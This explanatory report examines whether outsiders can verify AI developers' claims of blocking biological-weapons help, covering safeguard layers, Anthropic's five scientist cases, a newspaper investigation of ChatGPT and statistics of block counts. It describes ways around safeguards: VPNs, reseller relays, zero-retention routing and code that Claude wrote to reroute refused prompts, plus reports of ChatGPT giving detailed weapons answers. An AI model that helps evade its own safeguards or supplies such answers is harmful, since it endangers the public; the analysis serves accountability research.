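# Can outsiders judge whether AI developers block attempts to get biological-weapons help?

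## What do developers mean when they say they blocked a biological-weapons attempt?

General-purpose AI models such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are trained on large collections of text, including much published biology. They can explain how a virus enters a cell, help plan an experiment, or suggest why one failed. Students, doctors and scientists use them for this. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon could try to get the same help, and all three companies say they have safeguards to detect and stop such people.

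Outsiders mostly learn about those safeguards from the companies themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published a threat report (a developer's account of misuse it found on its own service) with five cases of scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support weapons development. In four of them, Claude had done a good deal of work for the scientists before Anthropic closed their accounts, as Anthropic openly acknowledges in the report. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* carried a summary in which the company had "blocked" the scientists. A reader would naturally take that to mean that they had asked for help and got none.

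### Uplift, novices and experts

Developers call the harm they want to prevent "uplift", meaning how much further a person gets towards a harmful goal with an AI model than with the other means available. A model gives no uplift by repeating a textbook fact that anyone can find in a minute, even if the exchange looks alarming, but it may give a lot by patiently helping with a step that beginners usually fail.

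What developers mean depends on what they compare the model with. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) compares it with the internet, and the company has run trials in which one group drafted a weapons plan with the internet alone and another had Claude as well. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out the abilities that oblige the company to add protection, uses a baseline without generative AI. Neither baseline quite matches the position of someone whom Claude refuses in late 2026, who may have access to another company's model. Google does consider other models later, when it decides whether a release is acceptable, and may count it in the release's favour that other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards.

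Developers worry about novices who want to reproduce a known agent but lack the training, and about trained scientists who want to go further, perhaps by making a known agent more dangerous or designing a new one. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) names both beginners and highly skilled actors, and adds that access to laboratories and materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one. A novice needs instructions and someone to ask when a step fails, while a scientist needs less explanation and more help with tasks such as reading, data analysis and study design. Anthropic argues in its threat report that openly stated malice is often a sign of an unsophisticated user, because capable people know that providers are watching and can present their work as ordinary research.

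Weapons work is easy to disguise because so much of it is ordinary research. Research is called dual-use when its results can serve medicine or defence and can also serve a weapon. Several states pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny doses of it, as Botox, to treat migraine and smooth wrinkles. A neurologist and someone in a weapons programme might use the same words to ask how the toxin acts on nerves. Even the person asking may not know that the work is for a weapon. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom assumed that their work was basic or defensive science.

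### The safeguards, in the order in which a request meets them

No single check deals well with both the novice and the scientist, so developers use several layers of checks, which they call defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review for policymakers chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides these layers into training, deployment and monitoring afterwards. Companies' versions differ, and OpenAI withholds details that would help people get around its safeguards, but the broad sequence is similar.

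Blocking starts before a user asks anything about biology. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and it tries to turn away users who connect from them. This check applies whatever the user wants to ask, so it would stop a schoolteacher as well as a weapons designer. Users can get round it with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to start somewhere else, or through a reseller who buys access in a permitted country. Users in all five of Anthropic's cases had evaded the company's regional controls. The check leaves a record of accounts and connections, but that record can mislead. One account that Anthropic investigated, opened with a randomly generated email address, turned out to be a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

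The model itself may refuse a request that gets through, as its developer trained it to do. OpenAI trains its models to decline plainly harmful requests and to answer dual-use questions only in general terms, without detail that a novice could act on. *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, Teran's commentary for the non-profit NTI, describes OpenAI's sorting of requests as a traffic light. Red covers direct requests for weapons help, which the system blocks at once. Yellow covers information with both dangerous and legitimate uses, which typically gets a non-specific reply, and green covers basic science. It is hard to say whether a deliberately vague answer to a yellow question counts as a block.

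The model bases this judgement on the material it is given. It has no good way to verify a claimed employer or detect that the same person has asked a related question under another name. Refusals are probably also the least well documented, since a refusal in a stored conversation looks much like any other reply until someone searches for it.

Safety classifiers are separate systems that read prompts or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. They can block a prompt before the model starts to answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, from August 2026, describes them as smaller AI systems that detect when somebody asks Fable 5, then its top public model, for a safeguarded biology task, or when the model produces a harmful output. According to Anthropic's help pages, the classifiers also check files, web search results, stored memory and material from connected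 services, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. Google's safeguards for Gemini 4 Argon, its new frontier model, combine several kinds of classifier with simple pattern-matching rules, probes of the model's internal states and monitors of its written reasoning, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi. He complains that Google keeps the details vague.

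Anthropic has changed which biological content its classifiers block more than once. When Fable 5 launched, the testing firm Vals AI reported a refusal rate of nearly 100 per cent on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article on the education site DeepLearning.AI. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard stops), but still barred dual-use work in fields like virology and toxicology, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Fable 5.2 followed in November with about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1. Its classifiers still stop most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks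 fell because Anthropic changed its filter, so outsiders can't infer from the drop how many people wanted a weapon.

A classifier can also permit dangerous work. In Anthropic's two cases on venoms and toxins, the classifier let most of the work through. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices from obtaining known weapons of catastrophic potential. When a classifier does block something, it leaves a better record than a refusal does. At OpenAI, a filter that judges an answer unsafe stops it and triggers an automated review, with a human reviewer where needed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the charge for a request depends on which classifier fired and when, so Anthropic presumably stores both.

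When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, Anthropic's service by default passes the request to a weaker model, currently Opus 5 for biology, which answers instead. Opus 5 has its own classifiers, and if a user has turned off switching there, a block pauses the conversation. The user can then reword the message or send it unchanged to a less capable model. Anthropic reasons that Opus 5 has less biological ability than Fable and so cannot help a malicious user as much. Yet in one of the five cases, Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers did not stop it, partly because the application concerned weakening a virus. When a request is rerouted, a full log would show both a block and an answer to the same question.

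All of this takes seconds. Reviewing stored conversations is slower but covers more ground, because investigators can follow one account over weeks and link it to others. Teran describes OpenAI's finding that weaponisation would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions, which gives reviewers a chance to notice a pattern that no single message reveals. Context also matters a lot in review. Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Reviewers then saw that a military research institute was to do the work, and the company opened a wider investigation. But review comes late, when a model may already have exchanged thousands of messages with the user, and the investigators' file stays inside the company unless the company chooses to share it.

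The review may end in an account ban. A ban stops further use of that account but cannot take back answers already given. It also does not keep a determined user out for long. The operator of a relay platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 had access again within days. A ban leaves a record of its date and stated reason, but that reason may not be the conduct that raised concern. In both toxin cases, Anthropic says the bans were for breaking its regional rules.

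As a last step, developers refer some cases to authorities. OpenAI says it may notify law enforcement in egregious cases. Anthropic gave its findings on the relay platform to government authorities and to the other AI companies affected. A referral gives someone outside the company a record, which matters for any later check of the company's account, although the public may never learn what the authorities did with it.

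### Zero data retention and trusted access

Much of this sequence depends on stored conversations, but some customers use zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no record of prompts and answers. This can appeal to hospitals and law firms, for example. A classifier can in principle still read each request as it passes, but neither the provider nor an auditor can review the conversation afterwards or compare it with others. The provider would presumably still know that the account existed and how heavily it used the service. In the chikungunya case, the relay platform sent its users' traffic through a zero-retention service, which Anthropic believes was meant to hide the content, and users kept reaching Claude that way after the bans. Anthropic now lists data retention among the things it needs to offer advanced biology safely. Any total of misuse that a company detects by reviewing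 conversations leaves out this traffic, and outsiders do not know how much of it there is.

Trusted access programmes give verified users abilities withheld from the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different filters (a system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, tests and safeguards at release). Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has looser ones and is available to vetted people and organisations. Life scientists can apply for access through a verification programme. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) describes access for trusted researchers who work on vaccines and other countermeasures. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends trusted access for specialised biological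 AI models, with "know-your-customer" checks on each user.

Anthropic concluded from its toxin cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities, because a classifier cannot work out a user's intent in technical dual-use work. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. Verification establishes who users are and where they work, but the people in the five cases were working scientists, so a provider would still have to decide which institutions to trust. The scheme also adds another reason for a block, because an unverified vaccine researcher may be stopped by the same filter as a would-be attacker.

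### Four things that "blocked" can mean

With all these layers in place, a statement that a company blocked an attempt can describe at least four different events.

1. The user got no answer, because the model refused or a classifier stopped the exchange. This is what first happened to the chikungunya grant application.
2. A weaker model answered. Fable's fallback to Opus 5 does this automatically. In the avian influenza case the researcher worked for weeks with two of Anthropic's weakest models, and the company credits its classifiers with keeping the work off the stronger ones.
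3. The model answered and the company closed the account later, as with the orthopoxvirus application.
4. The company denied access for a reason unrelated to biology, such as the user's location. That was the formal ground for the bans in the toxin cases, where Claude had also already answered.

The user may end up with anything from nothing to a finished document. One case can also pass through several of these stages. The block on the chikungunya application was followed by bans and then new accounts, and Claude later gave editorial help with the same group's research papers. A company that reported only "one attempt blocked" here would be accurately describing a single afternoon in May but leaving out what followed.

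### The capability levels that trigger the safeguards

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities and apply stricter safeguards only to those that have reached a set level or might have. The table gives the main levels for biology as of late 2026.

| Company | Level | What the level means | Recent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1 | The model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon | Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 here |
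| Anthropic | CB-2 | The model could stand in for the rare experts whom a novel weapon requires | Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 fall short |
| OpenAI | High | The model could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a biological or chemical threat | OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 Instant as High |
| Google | CBRN uplift level 1 | The model gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | Google cannot rule out that Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, approaches this level for biological information |

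CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. Google also has a lower "tracked" level, for uplift that could lead to significant but not severe harm.

The companies' levels are similar but not interchangeable. Anthropic and OpenAI define the lower level by the user's training, while Google defines it by the user's resources and the scale of the harm. All the levels describe what a model could do with its safeguards off, so a company that announces a level has not yet said whether its safeguards work.

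Many of the classifications are also precautions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the system card for a 2025 product, applies the High level but says the company had no definitive evidence for it. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* says the company is "treating" the model as High. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 says the company "treats" the model as CB-1 and gives it the expanded biological safeguards that Fable has. Those safeguards cover much of the work that trained scientists do, although Anthropic says no released model has crossed CB-2.

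The upper threshold is not fixed either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) agreed with the November decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, but asked what test result would have led to the opposite decision, which an outsider cannot easily tell. Each company makes the final judgement internally. OpenAI has an advisory group of its own leaders and a board committee to oversee such decisions, and Google's framework leaves an "appropriate governance function" to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

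### Where the public evidence comes from

Public evidence about this comes in four kinds. Threat reports describe real users in more detail than any other source, but they include only the cases that a company found and chose to publish.

System cards and similar documents describe a model and its safeguards around the time of release. These documents have grown long. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to 217 pages, with separate sections on what the safeguards cover, how well they resist attempts to bypass them, and what independent testers did. The company writes the document and chooses what to include.

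When people outside the developer test a model, readers need to check what they tested. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, examined two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and OpenAI switched off the biological content filter for the whole week. The results therefore show how much the model knew about biology, but not whether the filter would have stopped anyone from using that knowledge.

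Journalism is the fourth kind, and so far it has relied heavily on the other three. For example, Constantin and Help Net Security reported Anthropic's own figures for the fall in biology blocks.

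## What have the companies reported so far?

The fullest account so far is Anthropic's threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. A small part of it is about biology, and the rest is about hacking, influence operations, surveillance, scams, conventional weapons and "distillation", in which another developer secretly trains its own model on Claude's answers. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones.

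The people in the five biology cases are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm. It chose cases in which the requests looked like ordinary research, so none of the five involves a novice asking for a recipe, even though its biology classifier is aimed mainly at novices.

### The five cases

| Research | How Anthropic found it | Which model answered | What a safeguard stopped | What happened afterwards |
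|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chikungunya:** grant application for gain-of-function work on how the virus spreads and evades immunity | The biology classifier blocked the request in May 2026, and reviewers then investigated | None at first. Claude (model not named) later edited the group's write-ups | The classifier blocked every exchange about the application | Anthropic banned the accounts. The operator was back within days and sent sensitive prompts to other companies' models |
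| **Avian influenza:** plans for experiments on how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals | Anthropic found the researcher in May 2026 and does not say how | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5, over several weeks | Nothing on these two models. Anthropic credits its classifiers with keeping the work off stronger ones | Anthropic banned the user |
| **Orthopoxviruses:** grant application for work on genes that disable immune defences | Anthropic does not say what drew its attention | Opus 5, which drafted the whole application in about an hour | Nothing | Anthropic banned the account, which turned out to be a reseller's relay |
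| **Venoms:** an atlas of venom peptides and software to generate improved ones | Anthropic does not say | Claude (model not named) | Very little, by design | Anthropic banned the account in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions |
| **Toxins:** computer redesign of several toxins for a national research programme | Anthropic does not say | Claude (model not named) | Very little, by design | Anthropic imposed a ban in May 2026, again under its regional policy |

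In the chikungunya case, Anthropic investigated after the block and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic offers no service. Many were virologists, some with ties to military institutions.

The platform's zero-retention service hid its customers' requests from Anthropic. Anthropic presumably learned as much as it did because the platform's developers were less careful about their own conversations. They used Claude to help build their software, through resold and fake accounts that the zero-retention arrangement didn't cover, and in those conversations they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's blocks.

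The developers responded to this by adding a fallback that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. After the bans, they changed the service to send biology prompts to more permissive models, and they wrote a test that failed if a prompt Claude would normally reject reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code because the developers presented it as a fix for a model that refuses too many harmless questions.

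This is probably the best evidence in the document that the classifier works on the material it targets. People rarely build and test a way around a filter that lets everything through, and these developers had no reason to flatter Anthropic. It is also evidence that the scientists could send their question to a competitor's model instead. Anthropic does not name the competitor or say how its model answered, and outsiders have only Anthropic's account of what the code did.

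Claude later edited write-ups that described the altered virus mainly in terms of functions it had lost, and Anthropic inferred from them that the research had also continued beyond a funding proposal. In its conclusions, Anthropic still cites the case as one of two in which its classifiers "robustly guard" the content they are meant to restrict.

Anthropic's other example involves avian influenza. A researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about designing experiments, analyzing data and choosing what to do next. Labels on the sequencing data suggested that the research group probably had the virus in its laboratory. Anthropic may be right that its classifiers kept this work off its stronger models, but it describes no request from this researcher that a stronger model blocked. Someone might also use a small model because it is cheap or familiar.

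Anthropic estimates that the researcher got only limited uplift, and it calls the help "primarily clerical". It lists data analysis, study ideation and study design as the clerical work, though many scientists would find that description odd. Readers who cannot see the messages cannot check whether it is accurate.

The orthopoxvirus application came from a customer of a reseller relay. Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and contingency strategies for a state-associated laboratory that said it had access to high-containment facilities. The application concerned genes that these viruses use to shut down a host defence. Its stated aim was to weaken the virus, but Anthropic worries that the same knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or enhance the genes' function. Anthropic gives no estimate of uplift for this case, although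 the model was stronger than those in the influenza case and did more of the work.

In the venom case, the researcher's stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. The atlas also covered paralysing molecules, some derived from toxins on the export-control list of the Australia Group, an informal group of states that coordinates such controls. Anthropic learned from the researcher's conversations that a state programme supported the work. The company adds that international compliance assessments had raised concerns about this class of toxin in that location, and about the use of AI with such toxins.

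The researcher in the toxin case also worked on a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus that the World Health Organization treats as a research priority. The researcher used Claude to help write quarterly progress reports and asked it to keep the agents' identities vague, which may have been an attempt to conceal the work or just caution about unpublished research. The formal ground for the bans in both cases was the regional policy, so it is unclear whether Anthropic would have acted against a scientist doing the same research in a country it serves.

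Anthropic says what first drew its attention only in the chikungunya case. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, the company lists detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as the places its leads come from, but it does not link any of the other four cases to a specific source. Outsiders need this information to judge the safeguards, because a case flagged by a classifier is evidence about how well the classifier works, while a case that began with a partner's tip may be one the classifier missed. Four of the five cases date from May 2026, so a single investigation may have turned up several of them.

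Other parts of the same document are easier to check. Anthropic's account of a network of fake dating apps lists web domains and a network address that other investigators can look up, and its account of a Russian espionage campaign refers to a Microsoft report from July on the same method of theft. The biology cases include nothing similar to check, because Anthropic withheld the institutions, the countries and most of the scientific detail, partly to protect the scientists.

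### How five cases became five blocks

Most headlines reduced all this to the word "blocked". The New York Times ran *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Fox Business ran the nearly identical *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, and the Associated Press story on the site of the broadcaster WDBO opened with the news that Anthropic had "blocked efforts by bad actors". The physician Céline Gounder (2026) wrote in the subtitle of her newsletter article, *Anthropic report*, that Anthropic had "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats".

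Taken literally, that number is wrong. The influenza researcher alone exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, and the relay in the orthopoxvirus case exchanged tens of thousands across all its customers. If a block means that the user asked for help and Claude gave none, Anthropic documents a block for one piece of work, the chikungunya application.

The text of McPhillips's CNN story, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, was more exact than its headline, saying that the company had blocked "multiple accounts". All five cases involved account bans. Singh (2026), in the Business Standard article *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reported the operator's return under new identities and the weeks of bird flu work on weaker models, neither of which the headline mentioned.

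Some outlets also overstated what the scientists were doing. Anthropic wrote only that the work *could* support the development of biological weapons. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents weapons research as an established fact. So does the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, whose opening sentence describes researchers using the models "to develop biological weapons".

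Anthropic's own wording, not just the journalists', suggests a clean stop. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) quotes the company's summary, which promises to explain "how we found and stopped them", and reports its statement that it was able to disrupt every operation it mentioned. "Disrupt" is a fair word for closing an account, but a poor one for what happened with the chikungunya platform, because Anthropic was still closing related accounts as it found them.

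### The 30-day sweep

Besides the five cases, Anthropic reports that it searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

Anthropic counted 35 research projects, not 35 weapons attempts, in a 30-day period, and it searched only activity that it had linked to a particular group of institutions. It does not name the institutions or explain how it made the link. It also does not say which 30 days it searched, how many of the 35 projects had dual-use potential, or whether the five published cases are among them. The search could not cover zero-retention traffic and would have missed a lone user with no tie to these institutions.

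Anthropic also did not count how many requests its safeguards blocked. It says Claude's contribution in the dual-use cases ranged from organising documents to "true research assistance and acceleration". If anything, the sweep is better evidence of how much work the safeguards let through than of how much they stop.

Anthropic treats the cases as evidence that state actors of concern run significant dual-use research, often knowing that it is dual-use, and routinely get around Anthropic's access controls. It does not conclude from them that Claude is about to help bring about a biological threat.

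The claim about evasion is well supported, since users in all five cases had disguised their locations. The claim about awareness has weaker support. In the venom case, for instance, Anthropic points out that the researchers cited articles on the dual-use nature of protein design, but a conscientious scientist might well cite them too.

Anthropic also argues that AI providers now see things that governments and international bodies cannot, because scientists unintentionally disclose sensitive details to chatbots. It gives the toxin case as its example. It also bases its call for data retention and trusted access on the five cases. A company that sells verified access has an interest in making that call, though the chikungunya case supports data retention.

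### OpenAI's threat reports and the Wall Street Journal

OpenAI has published at least four threat reports in 2026. In February it described bans on accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) covers accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to spread criticism of the United States. Its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published in July, covers fraudsters in Cambodia. In August the company described a pro-Russia operation that promoted a think tank with misattributed research, according to Fortune's *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

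These reports cover scams and influence operations. The public learned about requests to ChatGPT for help with biological weapons mainly from a Wall Street Journal investigation published on 25 July 2026. It covered hundreds of users around the world who had asked ChatGPT how to make and use biological weapons and poisons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) reports that the chatbot gave detailed and workable answers, and links the surge in such questions to an upgrade of ChatGPT in the summer of 2025.

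The Journal's sources were current and former employees of the big AI developers, including OpenAI, and policy advisers and researchers who study biological weapons. Pearl (2026) summarised the findings for Gizmodo in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". ChatGPT had explained things patiently, at a level suited to a high school student.

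The questions were more direct than those in Anthropic's five cases. Users asked how to spread a pathogen through the air, how to make a vaccine-resistant measles virus, and how to produce the poison ricin, according to Herald Business' *AI chatbots found to provide detailed bioweapon instructions*. The Romanian outlet Realitatea reports in *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* that the user who asked about ricin received a detailed explanation and then reportedly mentioned wanting to kill their parents.

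OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not notify the authorities. Herald Business notes that the United States does not require AI companies to disclose such queries. OpenAI told the Journal that most of the queries concerned poisons, and that it refers cases to law enforcement when it judges them to be credible real-world dangers. It also said that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests and evaluates them before release, and that its safety measures have become "significantly stronger".

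The "hundreds" of users include people who asked how to poison one person as well as people who asked about a contagious disease. OpenAI has not published a breakdown, so the number who asked about a contagious disease may be much smaller than the headline figure. The ricin exchange is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule on referrals. If the Romanian summary is accurate, OpenAI either did not regard a stated wish to kill two people as credible or did not apply its rule, and an outsider cannot tell which.

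Decisions inside OpenAI also affected how much ChatGPT answered. Before releasing GPT-5 in summer 2025, the company rated the model high-risk because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, but OpenAI lowered the rating that autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, because this could obstruct health researchers. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it loosened its biology filter a year later.

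Accounts of the Journal's investigation differ. Pearl places the requests in the summer of 2025, while *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* traces the cases to conversations from early 2026. Pearl also reads the Journal as strongly implying that the requests came from real users and not a company exercise. The Romanian account adds that people had put similar questions to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that the Journal could not establish whether the conversations were genuine attempts or tests of the chatbots' limits. These last two points are compatible, because a real user may ask an alarming question just to see how the chatbot responds.

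The Journal found apparent beginners openly asking for recipes, while Anthropic's published cases involve trained scientists with plausible research projects. Anthropic must receive crude requests too, and according to Herald Business, the Journal judged Claude and Gemini similarly vulnerable to them. Scientists at state laboratories presumably use ChatGPT as well. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an account of both groups, so outsiders can't compare how well their safeguards handle either.

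### Google and one user of Gemini

Google disclosed a case two days before Anthropic did. According to MixNews' *ИИ Claude пытались использовать для создания биологического оружия* (2026), a Russian-language article based on the BBC's coverage, a Google report from that Tuesday described a user who had tried to get step-by-step technical instructions from Gemini for making biological agents that could serve as weapons. A Turkish article, *Google'ın ardından Anthropic'ten de yapay zekayla biyolojik silah uyarısı*, gives the date as 8 September and says the user sought a complete guide to synthesising a biological weapon.

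The BBC was very probably referring to Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), since the date and subject both fit. Google's threat intelligence group, which mostly follows hackers, published it on 8 September as an update on hostile uses of Gemini and other AI tools since May.

MixNews reports what the user wanted but not who the user was, whether Gemini answered or which safeguard intervened. The request resembles those in the Journal's investigation more than the grant applications in Anthropic's cases. In its May 2026 threat report on cyberattacks, Google said it responds to misuse of Gemini by disabling malicious accounts. Even a confirmed ban in this case would not show whether the user had already got an answer.

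### Was Anthropic the first?

Anthropic writes that, to its knowledge, no private company, "AI or otherwise", had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform for developing biological weapons. The Washington Examiner put this more strongly, calling the report the AI industry's first known admission of its kind.

Google was first by two days if any published statement about a user's attempt counts as evidence. Anthropic may well have written its claim before Google's report appeared, and Google's brief mention of one user is hardly comparable to five case studies. The narrower claim that no company had previously described such cases in detail is much more plausible. But "AI or otherwise" includes every firm that sells synthetic DNA or laboratory equipment, and Anthropic does not explain how widely it looked.

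If the Journal is right, OpenAI had relevant evidence well before September. Its employees had found the conversations, experts had assessed them, and the company had closed the accounts. But the public learned of the findings through people who talked to a newspaper, and OpenAI commented only in reply. That arguably supports Anthropic's complaint that AI companies had been missing from the public discussion.

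### What outsiders can learn from each company

| Company | How the cases became public | What outsiders learn about the requests | Whether the model answered | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its own threat report, 10 September 2026 | Five detailed cases, plus roughly 35 research efforts in a limited sweep | Yes, at some stage in all five cases | Banned accounts and, in the chikungunya case, informed authorities and other AI companies |
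| OpenAI | The Wall Street Journal, 25 July 2026, with a reply from OpenAI | Hundreds of users, most of them asking about poisons | Yes, in some cases in detail | Suspended accounts and did not refer them to the authorities |
| Google | A Google report of 8 September 2026, as the press relayed it | One user who wanted step-by-step instructions | Not reported | Not reported |

Anthropic's record looks worse than Google's largely because Anthropic explained what Claude did for the scientists, so ranking the companies by the number of alarming details would penalise Anthropic for disclosing more. The figure of hundreds of ChatGPT users does not show that OpenAI has a bigger problem than the others, because it came from employees who spoke to reporters, and no equivalent figure is public for Claude or Gemini.

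All these cases involve three American companies, but people who want this kind of help can try other models. *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* reports that the Journal found similar questions put to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't show how xAI, Meta or the main Chinese developers record such requests or respond to them. This gap is serious in the case of the chikungunya group, because any answers it got to the questions Claude refused would be in another company's records, if that company kept any.

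Some requests to Chinese models may have ended up with Anthropic. Anthropic accuses two Chinese developers, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and passing off the answers as their models' work. Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period through a network of fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic does not say that any of these requests concerned biology. But someone who asked Moonshot's Kimi about a pathogen during those ten days may unknowingly have received an answer from Claude, and Anthropic would have recorded the request as coming from a fake customer in the wrong country.

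## What can be concluded from a number of blocked attempts?

None of these disclosures gives the number of dangerous biology requests that a company's safeguards blocked. Readers might want that number, and a large one would sound reassuring, but on its own it can't show whether the safeguards work. The number of blocks depends on how many people tried as well as on how many of them the safeguards caught:

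blocks = attempts × recall

Recall is the share of truly dangerous requests that a safeguard catches. Suppose a company blocked 90 attempts in a year. If there were 100 attempts, its recall was 90 per cent and 10 got through. If there were 9,000, its recall was 1 per cent and 8,910 got through. The company can't tell from the 90 blocks which of these happened, because it has no record of the attempts it missed.

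### Why a count goes up

Comparing one year with the next doesn't solve the problem. The table starts with an invented service that receives 200 dangerous requests in a year and blocks 90 of them. Each later row shows a different reason the number of blocks could double to 180.

| What changed | Dangerous requests | Blocks | Dangerous requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 200 | 90 | 110 |
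| Twice as many people look for weapons help | 400 | 180 | 220 |
| Recall rises from 45 to 90 per cent | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| The company widens its definition and also blocks 90 harmless requests | 200 | 180 | 110 |
| The service doubles its users, who are no more dangerous than before | 400 | 180 | 220 |
| Everyone who was blocked tries once more and is blocked again | 290 | 180 | 110 |

A safeguard has improved only if its recall, the share of real attempts it blocks, has risen. A company could correct for growth in users by dividing the number of blocked attempts by the number of users, but an outsider needs more information to separate the other causes of an increase in blocked attempts.

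Enforcement figures can change because a company changes its rules or how it counts. YouTube has published such figures for years, and Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* is a public log of revisions to them. Stricter rules on online gambling in early 2025 slightly raised the share of views that broke the rules, which could happen without any change in what people watched. A few months later, YouTube began counting each terminated channel once, even if it had several violations. After fixing a reporting bug, YouTube raised its total of removed comments for one quarter of 2023 from about 843 million to about 894 million.

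Repeat attempts can distort a count even more. In the distillation section of its September report, Anthropic describes a lab that sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the model's hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority. The lab then launched a larger attack using the techniques that had worked. A count of blocks would have shown thousands of successes against a single lab that still got what it wanted. These requests weren't about biology, but someone seeking help with a pathogen could do the same.

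One person could account for a large part of a year's blocks, since OpenAI estimates that a weapons project would take weeks or months of questions. Less determined users also repeat themselves. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), a study of how people mistreat chatbots, found that 37 per cent of the messages its detector had flagged were repeats, and in one category 66 per cent were.

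A falling count is just as ambiguous. The developers of the chikungunya platform presumably lowered Anthropic's count by sending sensitive prompts to other companies' models, even though their customers had not given up.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

A published total may also include harmless requests that a safeguard stopped by mistake. When dangerous requests are rare, these mistakes can easily make up nearly all of the total. Another invented service has 100 million conversations, of which 100 are dangerous. Its classifier flags 95 per cent of the dangerous conversations and 0.05 per cent of the harmless ones.

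- The classifier flags 95 of the 100 dangerous conversations and misses 5.
- It also flags 0.05 per cent of the other 99,999,900 conversations, which is about 50,000.
- Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that were truly dangerous, is 95 out of about 50,095, or roughly 0.2 per cent.

If this company announced that it had blocked 50,000 attempts to get weapons help, it would be overstating the true number about 500-fold, even though its classifier catches nearly everything it should. If it cut its false-positive rate tenfold, it would still have about 5,000 false alarms, and fewer than 2 per cent of its blocks would stop real attempts.

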